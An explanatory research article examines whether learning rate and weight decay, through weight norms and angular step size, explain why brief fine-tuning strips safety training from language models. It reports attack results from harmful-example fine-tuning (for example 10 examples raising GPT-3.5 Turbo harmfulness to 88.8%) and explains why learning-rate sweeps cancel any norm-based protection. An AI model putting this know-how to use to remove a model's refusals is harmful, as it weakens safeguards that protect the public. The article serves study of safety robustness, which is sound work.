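# Why brief fine-tuning can undo safety training: weight norms, angular step size and the evidence

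## Background: the loss of safety behaviour and the geometric explanation

Most companies that release large language models first train them to refuse harmful requests. A short run of further training can remove much of that behaviour, sometimes after ten examples, even when its only purpose is to make the model better at a harmless task. One of several competing explanations is geometric. It starts from two routine training settings, the learning rate and the weight decay, which together govern how large the model's weights grow and how far each update changes their direction. If this explanation is right, the initial training leaves a model easier or harder to change later, and models that are easier to change lose their safety behaviour quickly.

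### How developers make a language model

A large language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Its predictions depend on its weights, usually billions of numbers that training adjusts. Most of this adjustment happens in pretraining, which improves the model's predictions on an enormous body of text. A freshly pretrained model continues text fluently, but it has no settled habit of answering questions or declining to answer them until post-training.

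Safety training is the late stage of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's rules. Developers usually combine supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, with preference methods, which use judgements about which answers are better. Among preference methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards answers that people would rate highly, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers in which one is better than the other.

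Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small dataset, typically by a customer or outside developer. It is mechanically the same operation as safety training, and the standard procedure does nothing to keep the weights behind the model's refusals from changing.

### What one training step does

Most of a model's weights are in matrices, rectangular grids of numbers by which each layer multiplies its input. A training step takes a small batch of examples and computes the loss, a single number that measures how badly the model predicted them. It then computes the gradient, which gives the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights roughly the other way. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into an update, and the learning rate is a number that scales the update.

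AdamW, a standard optimizer for language models, keeps a running average of recent gradients and divides it, weight by weight, by their typical size. Because of that division, a matrix with large gradients and a matrix with small ones get updates of about the same size. AdamW also applies weight decay, which shrinks the weights by a small fraction at every step. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, write one step on a matrix $W$ as

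$$W_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,W_t - \eta\,u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the optimizer's update, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay coefficient. For pretraining, $\lambda = 0.1$ has become a kind of default, according to Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*. With a learning rate of 0.001, each step then takes one part in ten thousand off the matrix.

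Engineers originally shrank weights to stop a model from memorising its training examples. In current models that cannot be the main benefit. They contain normalization layers, which rescale signals to a standard size, so for many matrices doubling every entry leaves the output nearly unchanged. Such weights are scale-invariant: only their direction matters. (The invariance is approximate in real language models, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, but they find it a useful simplification.)

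A matrix with a million entries is a point in a million-dimensional space, and its direction is the direction of that point from the origin. Its weight norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is the point's distance from the origin. An update that barely changes this distance can still change the direction. The angle of that change, the angular step size, is roughly the norm of the update divided by the norm of the weights, in radians. An update of length 0.1 at right angles to the weights turns a matrix of norm 10 by about 0.6 degrees and a matrix of norm 5 by about 1.1 degrees. Weight decay therefore controls how fast the model changes by holding the norm down. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) uses this to explain why comparisons between optimizers can give such different results under different weight-decay conventions.

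Fine-tuning often leaves the original weight matrices unchanged. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes them and trains two much thinner matrices for each chosen one, adding their product to it. Methods of this family typically train less than 1% of a model's parameters, as Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues note in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026). The same geometry applies because adding the product slightly changes the frozen matrix's direction, and a given product changes it less when the frozen matrix's norm is larger.

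### The 2023 result

In October 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues published the best-known early demonstration, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, through the company's paid fine-tuning service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had released. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, thirty in each of eleven prohibited categories. GPT-4 scored every answer for harm from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

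Some runs used a few harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Others used Alpaca and Dolly, two public datasets of ordinary instructions and responses. An epoch is one pass through the dataset.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmfulness rate | Llama-2-7b-Chat, harmfulness rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
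| Alpaca, 1 epoch | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, 1 epoch | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. The ten-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. On Llama-2, it took five gradient steps, whereas the safety training had used thousands or millions of examples. The Alpaca and Dolly runs on Llama-2 used the officially recommended settings, so reckless settings cannot explain their results.

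Two side experiments by Qi and colleagues are directly relevant to the geometric explanation. In the first, they raised the learning rate for fine-tuning Llama-2 on Alpaca from 0.00002 to 0.00005 and cut the batch size. Safety generally got worse, which they tentatively attributed to larger and less stable updates. In the second, training for more epochs did not reliably raise the harmfulness rate. They suspected that the extra training had caused overfitting, which made the model less competent at answering harmful requests.

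The effect persists in newer models. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found at least one highly effective attack on each of 21 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), including the 2025 Qwen3 family. In October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute still reported in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that post-training protections often take few resources to undo, though the effort varies.

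The evidence for the finding about harmless data is less consistent. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with LoRA for five epochs each. On the datasets with checkable answers, safety generally worsened in the first two epochs and then improved. Only the smallest Llama ended up less safe on average, and one Qwen model ended up safer than it began. Some of the measured harm was spurious, because models trained to answer with a single letter did the same on safety questions, and the automatic judge marked many of those meaningless letters as unsafe.

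### Four links

The geometric explanation is a chain of four claims, any of which could fail while the others hold:

1. Learning rate and weight decay set the weight norm and the angular step size at the end of training.
2. That end state determines how far a given fine-tuning run turns the weights.
3. It also determines how much damage a given turn does.
4. Safety behaviour disappears in proportion to the turn, or to the damage.

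No known study measures the whole chain, from the angular step at the end of training to the refusals lost afterwards. The evidence is piecemeal, and support for one of the four claims does not strengthen the other three.

The claim that training settings fix the norm has the most developed theory. Updates tend to lengthen the weights, and weight decay shortens them. *Rotational Equilibrium* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2023) showed that these effects balance at a predictable norm, where the weights rotate by a predictable angle per step. The derivation treats gradients as pure noise, but its predictions held well in the real networks the researchers trained. The claim would be stronger if norms measured in finished language models matched the predictions, and weaker if they depended mostly on the initial weights or on when training stopped. Such dependence is a real possibility because developers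 commonly lower the learning rate towards zero as training ends. Weight decay acts through the product of the learning rate and the decay coefficient $\lambda$, so the pull towards balance fades too, and the final norm may reflect settings from much earlier in the run.

How far fine-tuning turns a model's weights depends partly on their norm, which carries over from earlier training, and partly on the learning rate, which whoever runs the fine-tuning chooses anew. At a fixed learning rate under AdamW, a matrix with half the norm should turn about twice as far per step. Scale invariance would let a researcher test this cleanly by rescaling one model's matrices without changing its answers, fine-tuning the original and rescaled versions identically, and measuring the angles. Equal angles would refute the claim. The existing evidence is less direct. Han and colleagues pretrained models with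 different weight decay and found that those with more than the default generally learned new tasks better afterwards. Higher decay should produce smaller norms, which would help explain this result, but the differences they found in the models' internal representations might also explain it.

The damage done by turning the weights through a given angle depends on sharpness, meaning how steeply the loss curves around the current weights. Sharpness could offset the benefit of a large norm: if a training recipe leaves a model with a large norm in a sharp region, fine-tuning would turn the weights only a little, but that small turn might still break the model. A fair test therefore has to hold the angle constant and compare the harm across models with different training histories. If the harm were the same for all of them, the end state of training would matter only through the norm.

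The last claim is the weakest, at least in its simple form. Strong evidence for it would be refusals that fell steadily with the angle, on the same curve whatever the learning rate or model. The learning-rate experiment on Alpaca gives some support, though nobody measured the angle. But two results for Llama-2 count against the claim. Training on ten harmful examples raised the harmfulness rate to 50.0% in five steps at a learning rate of 0.00005. One epoch on Alpaca's roughly 50,000 examples, in batches of 128, takes about 400 steps, and at a learning rate of 0.00002 it raised the rate to only 16.1%. If all the updates in each run had pointed the same way, the Alpaca run would have moved the weights about thirty times as far. Even if the Alpaca updates had pointed in random directions and the five attack updates in the same direction, the Alpaca run would probably still have moved them somewhat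 farther. These estimates are rough, but both runs started from the same model, so differences in starting norm cannot explain the results. The content of the data must therefore determine much of the outcome, and proportionality can hold at best among runs on similar data.

The recovery that Vishnubhotla and colleagues observed in later epochs is awkward for the same claim, unless the weights had begun turning back.

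Rival explanations fit this pattern more easily. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, such as "I cannot" or "I apologize", and leaves the rest close to what the pretrained model would have written. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The gradients were largest on the opening tokens, and the model's predictions shifted most there. A small change to the weights could therefore be enough if it is in the right direction. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other candidate explanations from the literature: safety behaviour that depends on a sparse set of weights, an "elasticity" that pulls a model back towards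 what it learned from its far larger pretraining data, and similarity between the fine-tuning data and the safety data. Step size could still play a role under any of these explanations. One way to test them against it would be to compare two runs that rotate the weights by the same angle, only one of which disturbs the predictions for the opening tokens or the sparse safety weights. If the model stopped refusing only in that run, the angle would be a poor explanation for the loss of safety behaviour.

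### Careless fine-tuning and attack

How much the geometry matters in practice depends on who is fine-tuning the model. Hossain and colleagues call it accidental tampering when a developer adapts a model for a harmless purpose and erodes its safeguards by mistake, and malicious tampering when harmful behaviour is the goal. A careless developer tends to use the default learning rate, run the job once or twice and stop when the task works, so whether the model still refuses harmful requests could depend on the weight norm it started with.

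Fine-tuning services give customers partial control over training. In 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo customers could upload any data that passed moderation, but the only training setting they could change was the number of epochs. OpenAI chose the rest, and a provider that controls those settings could in principle keep every step small. OpenAI is now phasing out self-serve fine-tuning of its own models. It closed the platform to organizations that had never used it on May 7, 2026, and the remaining customers will lose the ability to start new jobs on January 6, 2027.

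An attacker who holds the weights chooses the data, the number of steps and the learning rate. If a large weight norm halves the angle the weights turn per step, a higher learning rate restores it. The attacker can find the right value with a learning-rate sweep (the same run repeated at many learning rates), without knowing any geometry. Hossain and colleagues modelled such an attacker by trying 40 configurations for each pairing of model and attack. They kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 across the malicious attacks and 0.35 across fine-tuning on harmless data. The search also picked the most harmful configuration for harmless data, so 0.35 probably overstates what a typical careless developer would cause.

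The weight norm by itself should offer little protection against someone who tries a range of learning rates, beyond making them do a few extra runs. Sharpness could in principle offer more, but only if rotating the weights far enough to remove the refusals also ruined the model's general abilities, because a higher learning rate would not separate the two effects.

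## How learning rate and weight decay set the angular step size

AdamW's updates do not grow with the weights, so a higher learning rate can cancel the protection that a large weight norm provides. The algebra that shows this also gives the weight norm at the end of pretraining and the angle by which each step turns a weight matrix.

### Scale-invariant weights and their gradients

A loss $L$ is scale-invariant in a matrix $W$ if $L(cW) = L(W)$ for every positive number $c$. For example, an attention layer multiplies each token's vector by a matrix $W_Q$ to produce a "query", and some models, including the Qwen3 family, then normalize the query by dividing it by its size. Doubling $W_Q$ doubles the query, but the division cancels the doubling, so the rest of the model receives the same numbers and the loss stays the same.

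Two facts follow for any such loss, and *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers* (2022) builds its analysis on both. The gradient is perpendicular to the weights, because lengthening $W$ without turning it leaves the loss unchanged. The gradient also shrinks as the norm grows. To see why, add a small change $E$ to the weights. Scale invariance gives $L(cW + cE) = L(W + E)$, and differentiating both sides with respect to $E$ at $E = 0$ gives

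$$\nabla L(cW) = \frac{1}{c}\,\nabla L(W)$$

A push of fixed length turns a long arrow less than a short one, so it changes the loss less.

How much a larger norm slows training depends on the optimizer. Plain gradient descent moves the weights by the learning rate times the gradient. Doubling the norm halves the gradient, and the halved step acts on weights twice as long, so the angle of each step falls to a quarter. Researchers therefore call the learning rate divided by the squared norm the "effective learning rate". *Training Scale-Invariant Neural Networks on the Sphere Can Happen in Three Regimes* (2022) explains it as the rate that would produce the same changes of direction on a sphere of radius one. AdamW divides out the gradient's size, so halved gradients produce the same update and doubling the norm only halves the angle.

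### Growth, decay and the norm at which they balance

Squaring the norm of each side of the AdamW step, $W_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)W_t - \eta u_t$, gives

$$\|W_{t+1}\|^2 = (1-\eta\lambda)^2\|W_t\|^2 + \eta^2\|u_t\|^2 - 2\eta(1-\eta\lambda)\langle W_t, u_t\rangle$$

The first term is what remains after weight decay. The second is the growth from a step at right angles to the weights, as in Pythagoras's theorem. The third depends on the overlap between the weights and the update. A single gradient is perpendicular to a scale-invariant matrix, so the two don't overlap, but AdamW's update is a running average of gradients. At each step it keeps a fraction $\beta_1$ (usually 0.9) of the old average and adds $1-\beta_1$ of the new gradient. Each update therefore largely repeats the last few, which are already part of the weights, so it points slightly outward.

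In *Rotational Equilibrium*, Kosson and colleagues avoid this difficulty by following one gradient instead of one step. Momentum spreads a gradient's effect over many later steps, but the shares add up to one. After AdamW's division, a gradient moves each of the matrix's $d$ entries by about $\eta$ in total, so its whole contribution has a squared length of about $\eta^2 d$. If the gradients are random, these contributions lie at right angles to the weights on average, and each adds $\eta^2 d$ to the squared norm. Weight decay meanwhile removes about $2\eta\lambda\|W\|^2$ per step. The two effects balance at the equilibrium norm:

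$$\|W\|_{\text{eq}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\eta d}{2\lambda}}$$

The angular step also depends on the length of a single update. Averaging random gradients cancels much of them, and the squared length of $u_t$ comes to $d(1-\beta_1)/(1+\beta_1)$, or $d/19$ when $\beta_1$ is 0.9. Multiplying the update's length by $\eta$ and dividing by the equilibrium norm gives the angle. Wen and colleagues, who kept track of the small terms, obtained this form in June 2026:

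$$\text{angular step} = \sqrt{\frac{2\eta\lambda(1-\beta_1)}{1+(1-\eta\lambda)\beta_1}}\ \text{radians}$$

The angular step size does not depend on the size of the matrix or its gradients. It is proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the decay coefficient, while the norm is proportional to $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$. Doubling $\eta$ and halving $\lambda$ therefore doubles the norm without changing the angle.

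Van Laarhoven argued in 2017 that weight decay affects scale-invariant networks mainly through the effective learning rate. *Spherical Motion Dynamics* (2020) compared the weights to a body moving in a circle. If the norm is too large, the inward pull of decay exceeds the outward push of the updates and the norm falls. If it is too small, the push exceeds the pull and the norm grows. Kosson and colleagues extended the analysis to AdamW and other optimizers. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2024) without relying on scale invariance. In their language-model experiments, weight decay had no regularizing effect and amounted to a change in the effective learning rate.

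Under the same assumptions, the gap between the squared norm and its equilibrium value shrinks by a fraction of about $2\eta\lambda$ per step. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, the gap falls to 37% of its starting size in about 17,000 steps. A pretraining run of several hundred thousand steps is more than long enough to approach equilibrium, but some runs never do. Kosson and colleagues trained a small translation model in which weight decay was too weak to have much effect before training ended. The norm of such a model still depends on its initial weights.

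### How well the theory fits real networks

The derivation assumes that gradients are noise with no preferred direction and no correlation between batches, that training settings are constant, and that scale invariance is exact. None of these assumptions holds in a real run. Gradients are somewhat consistent whenever a model is learning. The theory covers weight matrices followed directly by a normalization layer, but in most transformers (the standard architecture for language models) the normalization layer comes before the matrix, as *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (Defazio, 2025) acknowledges. Where invariance fails, gradients can have a component along the weights, which Kosson and colleagues found acts like extra weight decay, positive or negative.

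Measured norms nevertheless follow the theory fairly well. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, Wen and colleagues tracked the norms of the attention matrices in all 32 layers. The norms rose quickly while the learning rate warmed up and fell as it decayed, as the formula predicts. In a sharper test, they trained one model with $\eta = 0.002$ and $\lambda = 0.2$ and another with $\eta = 0.004$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. The product $\eta\lambda$ is the same in both runs, so the angular steps should match while the norms differ by a factor of two. The two loss curves nearly coincided, and the query and key matrices they measured had roughly twice the norm in the second run. This would be hard to explain if the size of the weights itself mattered much for learning.

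An experiment with gradients that do push outward tests the theory from another side. Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026), in *The Gradient Difference Induced by Detaching the Denominator in QK Normalization*, trained a model of 17.65 million parameters and changed how gradients pass back through query normalization, so that every step pushed the query matrices outward. If $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the step that the optimizer takes, and $u$ the update's length, the norm settles at the value $R$ for which

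$$2\lambda R^2 = 2cuR + \eta u^2$$

The left side is proportional to the shrinkage from weight decay. The right side has one term for the new outward push and, as before, one for the growth from the update's length.

The outward push raised the average norm of the query matrices from 8.6 to 36.5 and roughly halved their angular step. From the middle of training onwards, the value of $R$ from this equation was within 10% of the measured norm. The theory therefore still works without the assumption that gradients have no lasting component along the weights, but only with a measured value of $c$. Learning rate and weight decay alone determine the norm only when that assumption holds.

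Chou (2025), in *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay*, doubts the geometric account. Chou trained a small image classifier with a version of AdamW that removes the growth in weight norm caused by the perpendicular component of each step. If that growth drove the balance, the weights should have behaved quite differently. But the weight norms were almost the same as with ordinary AdamW throughout training, and accuracy was 77.15%, compared with 77.45% for ordinary AdamW.

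Chou's experiment rules out the simple picture in which every step is at a right angle to the weights and the norm grows by Pythagoras' theorem, but it doesn't rule out the equilibrium norm. In Wen and colleagues' equations, with $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the perpendicular part of a single step accounts for only about one nineteenth of the norm's growth. The rest comes from the overlap that momentum creates between the weights and the update. Removing the perpendicular part should therefore lower the equilibrium norm by less than 3%, which would be hard to see on a graph. Zhang and colleagues' ordinary runs support this reading. Their updates pointed outward with an average cosine of 0.033, and momentum alone would produce about 0.045 at their peak learning rate and less as the rate fell. Chou also derives the same proportionality to $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$, assuming only that updates become independent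 of the weights.

### A worked example

This example uses a 4096 by 4096 matrix pretrained with $\eta = 0.0003$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\beta_1 = 0.9$. Its figures are the author's calculations from the formulas, not measurements.

The matrix has about 16.8 million entries, so the equilibrium norm is $\sqrt{0.0003 \times 16{,}777{,}216 / 0.2}$, or about 159. A typical entry is then about 0.039. Each pretraining step turns the matrix by about 0.0018 radians, or 0.10 degrees.

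Suppose we now fine-tune this matrix for 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. If the gradients are random, the updates partly cancel, so the total movement grows with the square root of the number of steps. The movement is then $0.00001 \times 4096 \times \sqrt{100} \approx 0.41$, which turns a matrix of norm 159 by about 0.15 degrees. If each entry instead moves in the same direction at every step, the movement is ten times as long and the turn is about 1.5 degrees. Real fine-tuning should fall between these two figures, and closer to 1.5 degrees when the dataset is small and repetitive.

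| | Pretrained with λ = 0.1 | Pretrained with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium norm | 159 | 50 |
| Turn per pretraining step | 0.10° | 0.32° |
| Turn over 100 fine-tuning steps, random gradients | 0.15° | 0.47° |
| Turn over 100 fine-tuning steps, fully consistent gradients | 1.5° | 4.7° |

Increasing weight decay tenfold divides a weight matrix's norm by the square root of ten, so the same fine-tuning run rotates the matrix about 3.2 times as far. This is the full effect of the norm in the geometric explanation. It is not negligible, but a developer would have to use ten times the usual weight decay to get it.

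Rounding can shrink the turn further. Some trainers store weights only in bf16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant digits, so an update that is too small relative to its weight is rounded away. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) calculated that entries larger than about 256 to 512 times the learning rate never move in this setting. With a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a learning rate of 0.000005, that froze about 90% of the entries. In the worked example, the threshold would lie between 0.0026 and 0.0051, far below the typical entry of 0.039, so again roughly 90% of the entries would not change. A matrix with a smaller norm would lose fewer of its updates, which adds slightly to the disadvantage of a small norm. Trainers that keep a 32-bit copy of the weights avoid the problem.

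### Why the norm lags when the learning rate falls

The example assumes that pretraining stops at equilibrium, with the learning rate still at its peak. If developers first lower the rate towards zero, the equilibrium norm, which is proportional to $\sqrt{\eta}$, also falls towards zero, while the effect of weight decay weakens. The equilibrium norm therefore changes fastest, in relative terms, when the actual norm has almost stopped following it. Defazio described this double effect in image classifiers, and Kosson and colleagues saw weights leave equilibrium late in training for the same reason.

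How far the norm falls depends on how long the learning rate takes to decay. Suppose the learning rate in the worked example falls linearly to zero over the last 20,000 steps. By the author's calculation from the balance equation, the norm then falls only from 159 to about 145 with $\lambda = 0.1$, but from 50 to about 30 with $\lambda = 1$, because the norm follows its target more closely when weight decay is stronger. The ratio between the two norms rises from 3.2 to 4.8. If the learning rate takes 200,000 steps to reach zero, the norms end at about 95 and 17, a ratio of 5.6. The final norm therefore depends on the shape and length of the schedule as well as the peak learning rate and the weight decay coefficient. Estimating a released model's norm from its published settings would require the whole schedule, so it is easier to measure the norm directly if the weights are available.

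The late fall in the weight norm makes the gradients grow. In a language model of 120 million parameters, Defazio saw the gradient norm more than double towards the end of training. To correct this, Defazio proposed AdamC, a variant of AdamW that reduces the decay coefficient in proportion to the learning rate. This keeps the ratio $\eta/\lambda$ constant, and therefore the equilibrium norm too. In a 200-billion-token run, AdamC kept the weight norms far more stable than AdamW and reached a lower loss. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains the corresponding calculation for AdamC, in which the equilibrium norm depends on the peak learning rate, not the current one.

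After the 200,000-step decline in the example, AdamW leaves the weight norm at about 95, while AdamC would leave it near 159, so the same fine-tuning run would turn the AdamW model's weights about 1.7 times as far. Nobody appears to have tested whether models trained with AdamC keep their refusals better.

### What a fine-tuning run inherits

The angular step at the end of pretraining doesn't directly affect how far fine-tuning turns the weights, because fine-tuning starts with the pretrained norm but uses its own learning rate. In the worked example, the last pretraining step at peak rate turns the matrix by 0.10 degrees, and a fine-tuning step with random gradients turns it by 0.0034 degrees. This thirtyfold difference is the ratio of the two learning rates. If pretraining had ended with a learning rate of zero, its final angular step would also have been zero, but fine-tuning would still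 have turned the weights.

Wen and colleagues' two models had nearly equal angular steps throughout pretraining, but one had about twice the norm of the other in its query and key matrices. If both were fine-tuned at the same learning rate, those matrices should turn about half as far in the model with the larger norm. Anyone comparing only the angular steps at the end of pretraining would wrongly expect the two models to respond alike. The second link in the geometric explanation therefore holds only if "end state" means the norm.

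Fine-tuning does not last long enough to change that norm much. At a learning rate of 0.00001 and with $\lambda = 0.1$, the equilibrium norm of the example matrix would be about 29, but the gap between the current norm and this equilibrium would take about half a million steps to fall to 37% of its initial size. In 100 steps, weight decay reduces the norm by 0.01%. A customer of a fine-tuning service who cannot change the learning rate therefore has to work with the norm that the developer left.

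### Why a learning-rate sweep cancels the norm

For a fine-tuner who can choose the learning rate, the norm is no obstacle. Take two copies of a model that differ only in that the scale-invariant matrices of the second are $c$ times as large. Both give the same answers. The second has gradients $1/c$ times as large, but AdamW's division removes the difference, so both receive the same update $u$. Now multiply the learning rate for the second by $c$ and divide its decay coefficient by $c$. Its next weights are

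$$(1-\eta\lambda)\,cW - c\eta\,u = c\left[(1-\eta\lambda)W - \eta u\right]$$

which is exactly $c$ times the next weights of the first copy. The same holds at every later step, so the two copies continue to give the same answers for as long as the training lasts. (AdamW adds a tiny constant to its divisor, which spoils the equality slightly.) Under plain gradient descent the learning rate has to rise by $c^2$ instead.

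A wide enough learning-rate sweep will therefore include a value close to the right one. Tuning the learning rate separately for each model also helps control for the weight norm. If two models pretrained with different weight decay still respond differently to fine-tuning at their own best learning rates, the norm is probably not the reason, and the difference must come from what the weights encode or how sharply the loss curves around them.

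The cancellation is less complete in practice. Some parameters, such as biases and the gains of normalization layers, are not scale-invariant, and a higher learning rate moves them faster whatever the norm of the matrices. Kosson and colleagues trained a small image classifier with many pairs of learning rate and weight decay that all had the same product, and its accuracy still varied, partly because the biases and gains moved at different speeds. A single learning rate also cannot compensate for norms that differ from matrix to matrix, for example when one layer's norm has doubled and its neighbour's has not. These effects might make fine-tuning a large-norm model somewhat less efficient, but they are far from enough to prevent it.

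### Adapters

LoRA freezes the pretrained matrix $W$ and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, times a scaling factor that the user sets. Weight decay during fine-tuning acts only on $B$ and $A$, so the norm of $W$ does not change. The learning rate controls how much $B$ and $A$ move, but the size of the scaled product also depends on the scaling factor and on how $A$ is initialized. The figures in the worked example therefore do not apply to a LoRA run at the same learning rate.

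The effect of the norm is, if anything, easier to cancel. If $W$ is $c$ times as large, multiplying the scaling factor by $c$ makes the whole sum $c$ times as large. The gradients of $B$ and $A$ don't change, because the larger scaling factor multiplies them by $c$ and the larger norm divides them by $c$. Training then proceeds exactly as before under any optimizer, at the same learning rate.

Adapters usually change a model's weights less than full fine-tuning. *NormTune* (2026) reports substantially smaller weight updates for LoRA and two related methods, especially in the earlier layers, even when the thin matrices had a rank (their smaller dimension) of 256. If the angle the weights turn through determined how much safety behaviour a model lost, adapters should be considerably safer than full fine-tuning.

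### Why the size of the turn explains so little

The turns in the worked example are small compared with those in pretraining. With random gradients, 100 fine-tuning steps turn the matrix by 0.15 degrees, only slightly more than a single pretraining step at peak rate. Even the 1.5-degree turn in the fully consistent case is no larger than about twenty such pretraining steps would produce with random gradients, and pretraining takes hundreds of thousands of steps. If turns this small could destroy refusals whatever their direction, rounding errors and small random disturbances would seriously threaten safety training.

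The measurements so far suggest that random turns as small as those in the worked example do little harm. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added random changes to the weights of four chat models, scaled to the norm of each layer, and counted refusals on 80 harmful requests. All four models stayed about as safe as before within a surrounding region, which the researchers call a "safety basin", and lost their safety abruptly beyond it. The changes ranged up to half of each layer's norm, in 20 steps along each axis. One step is a turn of roughly three degrees, so the basin must be at least a few degrees wide to show up. The test counted an answer as safe if it contained typical refusal phrases. This measure is crude, but it is unlikely to have created a plateau in all four models.

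Fine-tuning changes a model's predictions much more than random weight changes of the same size do. Shiromani measured this by comparing released models from successive stages of training. The two stretches of pretraining moved the weights by about 37% of their norm and affected predictions no more per unit of movement than random changes. Supervised fine-tuning moved the weights by about 15%, with about five times the effect of random changes per unit. Preference training with DPO moved them by a thousandth or less, with between about 400 and 23,000 times the random effect per unit. Shiromani tested predictions on ordinary text, mathematics and code, not refusals. But developers also use DPO for safety training, and a movement of a thousandth of the norm turns the weights by less than 0.06 degrees. If training can produce a behavior with so small a movement, an equally small movement in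 the right direction could plausibly remove it.

A small turn of the weights can change a layer's output a lot if the update lines up with the layer's inputs much better than the existing weights do. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn et al., 2025) expresses the relative change in a layer's output as the relative change in its weights times an "alignment ratio", which is the update's alignment with the inputs divided by the existing weights' alignment. In the paper's pretraining runs, the ratio soon fell to about one, so a 1% change in the weights changed the output by about 1%. The ratio can be much higher for a single example, because the gradient contains that example's own input and the update can line up with it perfectly. In a layer 4096 entries wide, weights unrelated to the input have an alignment of only about 1/64. In that extreme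 case the ratio is 64, and a turn of 0.15 degrees would change the layer's output for that input by about a sixth. The true figure is probably lower, because trained weights are better aligned than random ones. A handful of similar harmful examples comes closer to this extreme than a large batch of mixed text does.

Experiments with adapters also show that the size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) tracked Qwen models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters during training on mathematics problems. Training a random subset of the adapter's parameters changed the weights by about as much as training a well-chosen subset, but barely changed which words the model favoured. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), the relative size of an adapter's weight change helped distinguish models trained on repeated solutions from those that were not, but did not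 determine how much performance the models lost when training continued.

Zhang and colleagues come closest to changing only the angular step. In one version of their experiment, they kept only the part of the altered gradient that lengthens the query matrices. The norm grew to 3.5 times its usual value and the angular step fell by about half, yet the final loss was indistinguishable from that of an ordinary run. The model was tiny and the experiment slowed only one type of matrix, so it is weak evidence about refusals. But it shows that the angular step can change twofold, about as much as a fourfold change in weight decay would cause, without measurably affecting what a model learns.

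The two Llama-2 runs from 2023 are consistent with this when their turns are converted to degrees. If the matrices of Llama-2-7b-Chat had norms near 159, the five-step attack could have turned them by at most about 0.4 degrees, even with perfectly consistent gradients. The epoch on Alpaca, which was far less harmful, would have turned them by about 0.6 degrees with purely random gradients, and by more if the gradients were at all consistent.

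## Optimizers that fix the weight norm: Hyperball and its relatives

With AdamW, a developer influences the weight norm only indirectly, and the final norm depends on the whole learning-rate schedule. Some newer optimizers set the norm directly, including Hyperball, which Wen and colleagues published in June 2026 to make pretraining cheaper. Hyperball matters for the geometric explanation because the developer knows the norm in advance and chooses the final angular step.

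### How a Hyperball step works

Hyperball is a wrapper around another optimizer. Let $u_t$ be the inner optimizer's update for a matrix, and let $R$ be the norm of that matrix before training. Hyperball first rescales the update to length one, which gives $\hat u_t$. It then moves the weights a distance of $\eta_t R$ along $-\hat u_t$, and finally rescales the whole matrix so that its norm is $R$ again:

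$$W_{t+1} = R\,\frac{W_t - \eta_t R\,\hat u_t}{\|W_t - \eta_t R\,\hat u_t\|}$$

If the update is at right angles to the weights, the matrix turns by almost exactly $\eta_t$ radians, whatever the value of $R$. A learning rate of 0.01 therefore turns it by 0.57 degrees. An update that points partly outward turns the matrix slightly less, but *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that this correction matters little after the start of training.

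Weight decay has almost no effect in these optimizers, because it only shrinks the matrix and the rescaling restores its norm. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) proves that the effect vanishes to first order in the learning rate.

Wen and colleagues fix the norms of the weight matrices in the attention and feed-forward layers. This restricts the model little, because the normalization layer before each such matrix multiplies every component of the signal by a learned gain. Doubling the matrix and halving the gains leaves the output unchanged, so the gains can supply whatever scale the fixed-norm matrix lacks. Hyperball therefore leaves the gains unconstrained and trains them with ordinary Adam.

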